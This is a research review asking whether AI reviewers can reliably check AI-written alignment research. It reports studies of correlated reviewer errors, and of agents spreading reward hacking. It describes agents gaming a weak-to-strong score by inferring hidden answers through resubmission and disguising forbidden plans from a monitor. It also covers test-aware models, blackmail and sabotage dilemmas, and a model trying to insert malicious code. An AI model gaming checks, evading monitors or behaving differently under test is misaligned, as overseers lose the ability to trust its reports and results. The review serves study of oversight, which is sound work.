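With m at 30% and r at 0.5, the reviewer catches 70% of errors in general but only 35% of the errors that reach it. Tests with planted errors don't reveal this drop, because the author didn't make those errors. Even in Song's experiment, where Claude reviewed material it had written, the errors were not ones it had made naturally.

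The closest evidence comes from questions with known answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had open models check answers from themselves, other models in the same family and models in other families, on nine benchmarks that ranged from Sudoku to graduate-level science. Checking helped most when the answers came from a different family and least when a model checked its own. Models that were better at solving problems accepted wrong answers from themselves or their family more often, but accepted wrong answers from other families slightly less often.

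Some of this may be harmless, because a model that has already checked its work gains less from checking it again. Lu and colleagues found signs of self-checking in 96% of the answers from one strong family, Qwen3, and in only 1% to 2% of those from two older families. But a developer would get little benefit from using such a model to review its own papers.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect more cleanly with six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model wrote them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. For example, a model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of comparable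 ones of its own.

Simple remedies did not work well. When the models solved the problem again without seeing the wrong answer, they repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. When they used their own verdicts as feedback for five rounds, they corrected at most 6% of the initially wrong answers in any dataset. In a more specific check that worked better, the model first identified a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. With this check, models accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than with the best method that solved the problem afresh.

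Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't remove the problem if it makes similar mistakes to the author model. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy (the adjusted correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%). Kim, Garg and colleagues describe a simple mechanism by which a judge marks a wrong answer as right because it would have given the same answer.

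None of these experiments used whole research papers, and most used small or old models. A direct test would collect errors that research agents made on their own, confirm them by rerunning the work, and compare how often the model that made each error finds it with how often other models do.

### Where shared misses come from

Models learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same falsehoods from it. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) describes four language models that answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. All four got 172 of them wrong. If their errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong about 49% of the time to produce that many shared errors, which is hardly better than guessing.

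Distorted citations could spread in the same way. If the training text contains hundreds of papers citing the 1980 opioid letter as evidence that addiction is rare, both author and reviewer may learn that the letter shows this. A reviewer that can't open the source has to rely on memory, as the single models in Zubeldia and colleagues' tests did. Opening the source would correct a false memory of the letter, but it wouldn't correct a wrong belief that no single source could disprove.

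Wang and colleagues note that AI-written papers and reviews may also become training text for later models, though they find little direct evidence of this so far. If it happens, later models could learn errors that earlier AI reviewers missed and treat them as fact.

Training methods may also matter. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and their early analysis suggested that changing a model's architecture might not be enough to make its mistakes differ again. Developers often train models to follow instructions in similar ways, such as by rewarding answers that people like. Models trained on similar judgments of what makes a good answer may learn to overlook similar faults.

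Reviewers also tend to miss the same omissions, as all the systems did in Litvak's test. If an author model doesn't report how many analyses it tried, adding reviewers that tend to miss that omission won't help.

### Do models prefer their own writing?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than other judges do. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every model in a test on medical questions did this. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers removed only about 8% of the bias, so anonymising AI-written papers is unlikely to make a journal's AI reviewer impartial.

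Other studies disagree about how common self-preference is. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models shared a preference for model-written text but had no detectable extra preference for their own. It also cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. These comparisons are hard to interpret because a strong model may rate its own answer highly when that answer is in fact better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that try to separate self-preference from answer quality by using tasks with verifiable answers.

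Familiarity may explain part of the pattern. Earlier work cited in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found that judges gave higher scores to text they found easy to predict, whoever wrote it. A model tends to find its own writing predictable, and may find other models' writing predictable too. If so, switching to another company's reviewer would remove only part of the bias. The preference should matter less when a reviewer must identify specific faults than when it gives an overall score, because a specific fault can be checked.

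### Ten drafts and one reviewer

Evaluations usually measure a reviewer's recall on one version of each paper, but an author system can produce many drafts. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of missing each unsound draft, independently of the others, and the author system submits ten unsound drafts. The chance that the reviewer catches all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so there is about a 97% chance that at least one passes.

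Drafts of the same paper are seldom independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined an automatic checker that marked sets of eight answers by a small model to the same question. The checker's errors within a set had a correlation of 0.53, so eight answers carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. If a single unsound draft has a 30% chance of passing review and errors across drafts have that same correlation, a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial) puts the chance that at least one of ten passes at about 60%. If the errors were independent, the chance would be 97%.

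Repeated attempts are not always harmful. Lu and colleagues studied systems that generate answers until a checker accepts one. If the system has some chance of producing a correct answer, the share of accepted answers that are correct eventually settles at the same level as after a single round of checking.

A research project may be unable to produce a sound draft because the effect it is looking for doesn't exist. Suppose this is true of 200 out of 1,000 projects, and the reviewer independently misses 30% of unsound drafts and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If each project submits one draft, 60 unsound papers pass, about 8% of all those accepted. If each project can submit up to ten drafts, stopping when one is accepted, about 194 unsound papers pass, along with essentially all 800 sound ones. Almost 20% of the accepted papers are then unsound, about the same as with no review.

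The author doesn't have to intend this. An agent that honestly revises its paper until the review is favourable is selecting drafts that the reviewer likes, and so is a developer who trains agents on the reviewer's approval. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that tests on a fixed set of papers can overestimate a reviewer's reliability once authors can adapt to the reviewer. A developer could reduce the problem by recording every submission, including rejected ones, and keeping a final reviewer whose comments never go back to the authors.

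### Agents that copy accepted cheating

Agents can also pick up errors from one another while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code always failed. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

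Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' work. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The agents all ran on the same unchanged model, so this correlation came from what they read, not from differences in training.

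Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, a recall of over 99%. The cheats stayed in the shared record with the reviewer's verdict beside them, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) also cheated. Some of these agents might have cheated without the example. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated simply because they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

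Warnings worked better if they came early. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record didn't show whether the cheat was accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they got no warning, 12 did after one warning from an honest teammate, and two did after a second warning. Once the record showed that the cheat was accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The results varied greatly between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so those experiments don't show how often cheating would start to spread on its own.

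Automated alignment researchers that share notes and code could spread an unsound method. If a reviewer approves one evaluation that has a revealing file name, other agents may reuse its code. 50 papers could then contain the same fault, and their agreement would look like replication. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected work from the shared record would stop the spread, though agents then couldn't learn from the rejection.

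### Human reviewers share errors too

People are not fully independent reviewers either. Goel and colleagues cite evidence that recruiters prefer candidates with skills like their own, much as AI judges favour similar models. People who forecast replications also shared errors. The prediction markets were too optimistic overall, and the experienced participants in the COVID-19 study judged claims alike but were no more accurate. Vaid compares the agents' behaviour to that of people in older experiments, who broke rules more readily after seeing signs that others had.

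A human reviewer who is no more accurate than an AI reviewer can still be valuable if the two make different mistakes. In TheoPhysEval, physicists found errors in their own solutions because a model's answers disagreed with theirs. That benefit shrinks if human reviewers ask the author's model to help write their reviews, because they may then miss the same errors as the model.

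## What automated alignment researchers have done and how it was checked

AI reviewers matter for alignment because of a plan to have AI systems do the research. In *alignment mvp*, a blog post written at OpenAI, Leike (2022) argued that people may be unable to solve alignment on their own but could build a "minimal viable product" (MVP), an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel.

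The plan assumes that judging research is often easier than producing it. Leike found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to think of a good one, so a model could suggest a million ideas and people could keep the best. Leike added that if people can't recognise a good idea even with AI help, they will also struggle to adopt good ideas from other people. Even if that is true, it doesn't make an AI's ideas safer to adopt.

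*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) defines the goal as AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building such a researcher should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and people might manage it even if they couldn't build the superintelligence unaided. The researcher could then help align its successors, with people still supervising. Carlsmith lists the difficulty of evaluating the research among the main ways the plan could fail.

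By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic and thought a human-level automated researcher was "in sight". Leike (2026) reported in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude was writing almost all of the research code. But Leike also called automated alignment research a "hard fuzzy task" and reported little progress on such tasks despite much work in 2025.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Crisp and fuzzy tasks differ in degree. Raising a model's accuracy on questions with a hidden answer key is a crisp alignment task, because anyone with the key can check the result. Deciding whether a model that passes an honesty test will also be honest in everyday use is a fuzzy task, because it has no answer key.

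Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Other fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it.

A crisp task can also contain fuzzy choices. Suppose an agent searches for situations where a model misbehaves. Counting the cases it finds is crisp, but the agent must choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the situations and how to interpret what the model does. A low count may mean that the model is safe or that the agent chose badly.

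Leike proposes avoiding the problem by starting with the parts of alignment where researchers can measure progress. Researchers at Anthropic tried this in two studies in 2026.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In the April study, Wen and colleagues had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do, and their feedback will then contain mistakes. To simulate this, the researchers used a small language model's answers to train a model about eight times its size. The small model's answers were often wrong, and the agents had to find a way for the larger model to learn as much as it would have from correct ones. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

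The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy after training on correct answers − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that gets the student to 75% using only the teacher's answers has recovered 15 of the 20 points between 60% and 80%, a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

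Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after a total of 800 hours of work. In the example, these scores would mean accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

The comparison favours the agents. The two people would have worked about 112 hours in total at eight hours a day, and they tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit test answers as often as they liked and see their score each time. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this made the test a way to choose between methods, so the 0.97 is probably too high.

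### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted:

- On maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right. It told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher.
- On coding problems, where the student had to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the program and read off the answer.
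- Agents trained the same method many times with different random starting points, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- Agents worked out some of the hidden answers from their scores.

The last trick works because each question has only two possible answers. If an agent changes one answer and resubmits, a higher score means the new answer is right, and a lower score means the old one was. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. On a test of 1,000 questions, five extra correct answers would raise the PGR in the example by at most 0.025, but an agent that repeated the trick for every question would learn all the correct answers. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and kept gaming the score.

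According to Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score. Neither the announcement nor the full report explains how they found these entries, so it is hard to judge how many they missed. The maths and coding tests included a set of unfamiliar, mostly harder questions, but this ordinary precaution would not have been enough, because methods that relied on shortcuts did well on those questions too. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on the chat task, which they thought was harder to game.

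### Did the methods work elsewhere?

A method's results on a different task are a better test of it than its original score. The agents had developed two methods on the chat task, and the researchers applied them to maths and coding, changing only the settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but worsened the results on coding.

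The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The method improved the score by 0.5 points, which could easily be noise. The announcement calls it the agents' "most effective method", but according to the full report its PGR was 0.78. Nobody has reported how the method that scored 0.97 performs on a production model.

Most of the evidence in Wen and colleagues' study comes from scores. They write that they could still understand the agents' methods, and that understanding and verifying them took far less time than inventing them would have. They don't describe how they verified the methods, and they report no replication by an outside team. Scores also can't show whether the analogy behind the experiment holds. A method that helps a model learn from a weaker model may not work when people supervise a system that understands more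 than they do, because people may make different kinds of mistakes than a weaker model does.

### Ten alignment failures

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covered problems closer to those of deployed AI systems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents retrain small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again. It could not train the model on a stronger model's answers.

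Each benchmark score measured how far a method moved the model from its untrained result (0%) toward a perfect one (100%). The overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark scores. A method that scored 80%, 50% and 20% on three benchmarks would score 43% overall, the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2. If it made no progress on one of the three, its overall score would be zero, so an agent could not win by doing well on a single benchmark.

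The table shows the benchmarks the agents optimised, another benchmark the researchers hid from them, and the share of the gap the winning method closed on the optimised benchmarks. The percentages come from Chen and colleagues' charts.

| Failure | Optimised benchmarks | Hidden benchmark | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench | 26% |
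| Concealing uncertainty | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, AbstentionBench, a test of stated confidence | SciQ uncertainty | 39% |
| Hallucination (claims that a given source doesn't support) | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits | 40% |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games | 41% |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | PrivaCI-Bench questions on EU privacy law | 57% |
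| Social bias | Reference letters, professional biographies, racial stereotypes | Scenes with two people in new occupations | 60% |
| Jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | 67% |
| Prompt injection (commands hidden in data) | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent | 79% |
| Deception | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench | 82% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | Tests of reward-seeking and of tampering with a marking scheme | MACHIAVELLI, reward against ethics | 96% |

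The percentages are somewhat too high because each winner was usually the highest-scoring of 150 or more methods. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high on average.

The hidden benchmarks are better evidence. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. Some were close relatives of the benchmarks that the agents had optimised, such as a different set of games for power seeking. Others differed more, such as the hidden test for prompt injection, which had the model use tools when the optimised tests did not. Optimising a variety of benchmarks also seems to have mattered, because the improvement did not carry over when agents optimised only one.

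Chen and colleagues then tested one leading method for each failure on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement held. They also ran Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge assesses the conversation. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length. Nobody had used Petri to choose these methods, so selection for good Petri results can't explain the improvement. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so an error that Claude models share could have affected both the agents' work and the audit.

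### A capability check that could miss real losses

A model can become safer by becoming less useful, for example by refusing more requests. The researchers therefore tested each trained model on 300 academic questions, 200 maths problems and 200 prompts with instructions it had to follow exactly. They rejected a method only if the trained model scored lower than the untrained model on one of these tests and the two scores' margins of error did not overlap. Because the tests had so few questions, a score had to fall by about 11 to 13 points for the method to be rejected.

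The winning methods all passed, but instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Those five falls are probably real. Under the usual statistical test for a difference between two scores, a fall of about eight or nine points would be significant here, because the test does not require the two margins of error to be completely separate. For reward hacking, one of the ten failures, the maths score also fell by ten points.

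Chen and colleagues state in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in its summary of the study that Claude had found fixes "without degrading capabilities". That claim is unsound because the evidence doesn't support it. A reviewer could catch this by comparing the summary with the appendix, but one who read only the summary would have no reason to doubt the claim.

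### The comparison with human researchers

The 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Each person had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents learned from every attempt. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

The summary's chart for deception makes the difference between the agents and people look larger than it was. It shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%, but the 85% averages several runs, apparently using the best method in each, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

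Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results either. The 30 runs that did so went about as well as the 30 in which agents chose their own direction. This suggests that a lack of human ideas didn't limit the agents on these tasks, though humans made the benchmarks.

### Claude as author and reviewer

The agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than the researchers could have rerun by hand, so Claude did much of the checking. Before each training run, a monitor running Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or answers from a stronger model. Another monitor compared the code with a short paper in which the agent described the method, a sensible precaution because many AI-written papers in the FabScore study did not match their code. The agents had to finish the paper before they saw any results, so they could not change the description to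 fit the outcome.

After the runs, Claude Opus 4.8 searched the agents' records, including their reasoning, for cheating. It confirmed 39 cases (2.4%). Agents resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score in 26 cases, wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format in 10, and tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor in 8. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard.

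The 2.4% is a minimum, because it counts only what the monitor found. The agents ran on the same model as the monitor, so their errors may be correlated. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but it warns that this might not hold for future models. This is weaker assurance than measuring what share of the cheating the monitor caught.

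The human researchers read the benchmarks more closely than any other part of the work. Before accepting a benchmark, they inspected about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses. This helps show whether the benchmark measures what its name suggests, but 25 examples can easily miss a fault that affects one question in fifty.

### Training a stronger model

Chen and colleagues also ran an early version of the plan to have AI align its successors. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 a version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

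This result is harder to interpret than the results on small models. Petri was an independent test in those experiments, but in this one Sonnet 5 was optimising its Petri score directly. Anthropic calls the winning data, about 2,400 examples, roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. But the experiment measured only the ten failures, and Anthropic's normal training has to address other problems too. No one tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a production model might well go through.

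### What a measurable outcome leaves out

Both teams chose problems on which they could score the agents. When it announced the April study, Anthropic called weak-to-strong supervision unusually well suited to automation for this reason. Chen and colleagues argue that fixing the ten failures they chose is comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, measures whether a fix works.

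The benchmark can show only that a model gives fewer deceptive answers on MASK. People had to decide that MASK was a good measure of deception, and someone still has to judge what the improvement implies about the model's behaviour in use. The UK AI Security Institute's warning about undetected errors is mainly about fuzzy judgements like these. The agents also have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it.

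### No direct test of finding errors in alignment papers

No published test seems to have measured how many known errors AI reviewers find in alignment papers, whether written by people or agents. Jin's study of 48 AI safety and alignment papers comes closest, but it compared AI reviews with human opinions rather than with known errors.

Ebadian and colleagues built their benchmark of flawed experiments with automated alignment research in mind, but they took the experiments from prominent papers in machine learning generally. They kept only papers whose experiments had a clear set-up, measure and comparison. This makes the flaws easier to define, but it leaves out much of the fuzzy work that distinguishes alignment research.

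Other tests are further from alignment research. Zubeldia and colleagues used astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and Litvak used psychology papers. Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,900 papers from two large machine-learning conferences for *CoCoReviewBench* and found that AI reviewers still had limited accuracy and were prone to making things up. Some of those papers are probably about alignment, but an overall score doesn't show how well the reviewers did on them.

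Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in research papers and another team uses agents to help find them. The two Anthropic studies could also supply natural errors. Someone could mix honest work with the methods that gamed the April score and the 39 cheating attempts from August, then count how many of the flawed items a reviewer flags. Claude found the 39 attempts, so they would leave out any cheating it can't detect. The test set would also contain only errors on crisp tasks. On fuzzy tasks, experts would first have to agree on what counts as an error.

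## Does the evidence justify trusting AI-checked alignment research

An AI reviewer's approval is a good reason to rely on a piece of alignment research if four premises hold:

1. AI reviewers catch most unsound claims in the settings where researchers have tested them.
2. Errors in alignment research resemble the errors in those tests.
3. Reviewers' misses are independent enough of authors' errors.
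4. People correct whatever slips through before it does harm.

Ordinary science relies heavily on correcting errors later. Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light waves travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether, and they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show how unreliable expert judgement can be. The mistake lasted for decades but hurt nobody. Poor review is tolerable in a field where errors are easy to fix later, but where they are not, review has to catch nearly all of them.

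### Do reviewers catch most unsound claims?

AI reviewers are fairly good at flagging planted errors. The best single systems catch about 70% of them, and pooled systems have caught more than 90%. AI reviewers seem much less reliable at flagging conclusions that go beyond the evidence. Twelve automated reviewers barely reacted to broken reasoning, and reviewers given only the text missed most of the fabrications that FabScore found in conference papers.

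Defenders of AI review can fairly reply that these results are already old. Claude's score on flawed experimental designs rose from 43% to 78% between two versions, and a developer can give its AI reviewer the code and logs as well as the paper, so recall will probably keep rising.

But the share of research that is unsound may rise too, because developers will give more capable agents harder work, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents behave worse on harder tasks. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. If the share does rise, a reviewer that catches a larger fraction of unsound claims could still pass as many of them as before.

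### Are errors in alignment research like the errors in the tests?

Alignment researchers can rarely measure what they care about, because the direct test is too dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. For example, testing a new drug directly on patients could kill them, but the result of a safe test in a petri dish may not hold in people.

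A company that wants an AI to make money has many options between these extremes. It can score the AI on a virtual trading account, then a real one, then the value of a whole business. Griffin argues that alignment might have no such intermediate options, because nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and adjust the training.

Alignment researchers rely on proxies, such as a test of honesty or an experiment on a weaker model. The most dangerous errors may come in judging what the results imply, but the benchmarks for AI reviewers mostly contain errors in the results themselves.

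The best reply is Carlsmith's argument that much alignment research resembles ordinary science. In some fields, people only have to check whether a number went up. In ordinary sciences such as biology, they have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether the interpretation fits the data, and they have done this fairly well. They have done much worse in fields such as philosophy and futurism, where experiments and proofs seldom settle questions. Carlsmith would first automate the many alignment experiments that resemble ordinary science, then use the results to improve how people evaluate the rest of alignment research.

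An AI reviewer's record in machine learning is relevant evidence of how well it can check experiments like these. The record is less relevant to how well it can check the inference from an experiment to a prediction about a more capable system, and an overall safety assessment depends on that inference.

### Tests that the model recognises

A result can replicate perfectly and still mislead if the model recognises the test every time. Recent models often look for signs of a test even without a clue as obvious as a revealing file name. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

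A model may register that it could be in a test without behaving any differently. Anthropic looked for a link between awareness and behavior using tools that read a model's internal activity. An AI judge connected the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5. But according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

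A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which models tend to cheat and added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers only one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

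Suppose a model cheats 34% of the time in real work and 7% of the time when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 96% of tests. An evaluation would measure a cheating rate of about 8% (0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34%). A second team repeating the evaluation, or an AI reviewer rerunning the code, would also get about 8%. Testing thousands more cases would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 8%, not the 34% that occurs in real work.

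When a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour deserves much less weight as evidence than its bad behaviour. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software belonging to real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

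Researchers may be able to measure the problem by looking inside the model. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to detect when it is aware of being tested but doesn't write this down. Researchers could then alter the model's internal activity so that it stops treating the situation as a test, and see whether its behaviour changes. A reviewer could reasonably ask for that comparison in any paper that reports good behaviour, although outside researchers would need the developer to give them access.

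Engineering methods can also reduce how much people have to judge. Engineers who test self-driving cars, for example, can list the situations that matter and measure how many their tests cover. Doing the same for an alignment evaluation would expose many gaps, but it would not help with a system that behaves differently because someone is testing it.

### A better score without a safer model

Training can also break the link between a proxy and the behaviour it is supposed to measure. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

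Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. This only lowered the rate to 15%. Including the AI's ethical reasoning in more of the examples lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Anthropic had used it on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had a near-zero blackmail rate, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

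A paper that reported only the fall from 22% to 1% could have correct numbers and code, and its result would probably replicate. Concluding from it that the model was now safer in general would be unsound, but an AI reviewer would have to notice that the audit was missing to catch the error.

The study also gives some support to Carlsmith's view, because ordinary experiments exposed the problem and pointed to a better method. Kutasov and colleagues trained another copy of the model on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of conversations in which an AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. This copy did as well on the three tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and better on the audit. Using several different proxies makes it harder for a model to improve on all of them without becoming safer.

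Anthropic concedes in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, its summary of the August study, that its audit tool Petri is a proxy for real-world misalignment. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* adds that the misaligned behaviour found in models so far is the easy version, because people can readily verify that it is misaligned. A reviewer's success with obvious cases such as blackmail is weak evidence about failures that people would struggle to recognise.

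### Errors within papers

Bowkis and colleagues set out the most complete argument against relying on automated alignment research, and it applies even if no AI sabotages the work. In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps people assess the next. Each overall safety assessment must show a low risk and be calibrated, meaning that about 1% of systems with an estimated 1% risk of scheming are scheming.

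One way for the plan to fail is that individual papers are wrong because someone misjudged what a proxy implies. Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to spot. Besides the pressure to produce work that looks right, they give several reasons:

- Agents can make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. A model under test might, for example, recognise from subtle features of the text that another model wrote the test.
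- Agents produce far more research than people do, and reviewers under pressure to get through it may check it less carefully.
- Solutions for very capable systems may depend on concepts or arguments that people can't follow.
- Agents may come to design the measures of success that they now only try to improve. A flaw in one measure would then affect every paper that uses it.

These are mostly predictions, and some could be wrong. An AI reviewer might be better than a person at spotting mistakes that only an AI would make, or it might miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the paper. Nobody has measured which is more common in alignment research.

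### Errors in combining papers

A set of papers can also lead to a wrong overall assessment even when every paper is sound. For example, ten papers might each report evidence that a new model is not scheming, while all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. Bowkis and colleagues give an example of such an assumption, the theory that AI assistants behave like human characters they learned about in training.

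If ten papers each had an independent 10% chance of failing, all ten would fail once in ten billion cases. If they instead shared an assumption that had a 10% chance of being wrong, and failed only when it was wrong, all ten would fail in 10% of cases. The average number of failures is one either way, so a reviewer who grades each paper separately would see no difference.

The difference greatly affects the overall safety assessment. Suppose ten papers each report a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. A developer starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce this to about 0.1%.

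Now suppose that all ten tests assume that the model can't recognise them. There is a 10% chance that this is false, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. Then:

- chance that a scheming model passes all ten = 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101
- chance that a model that passes all ten is scheming = 0.101 ÷ (0.101 + 1) ≈ 9%

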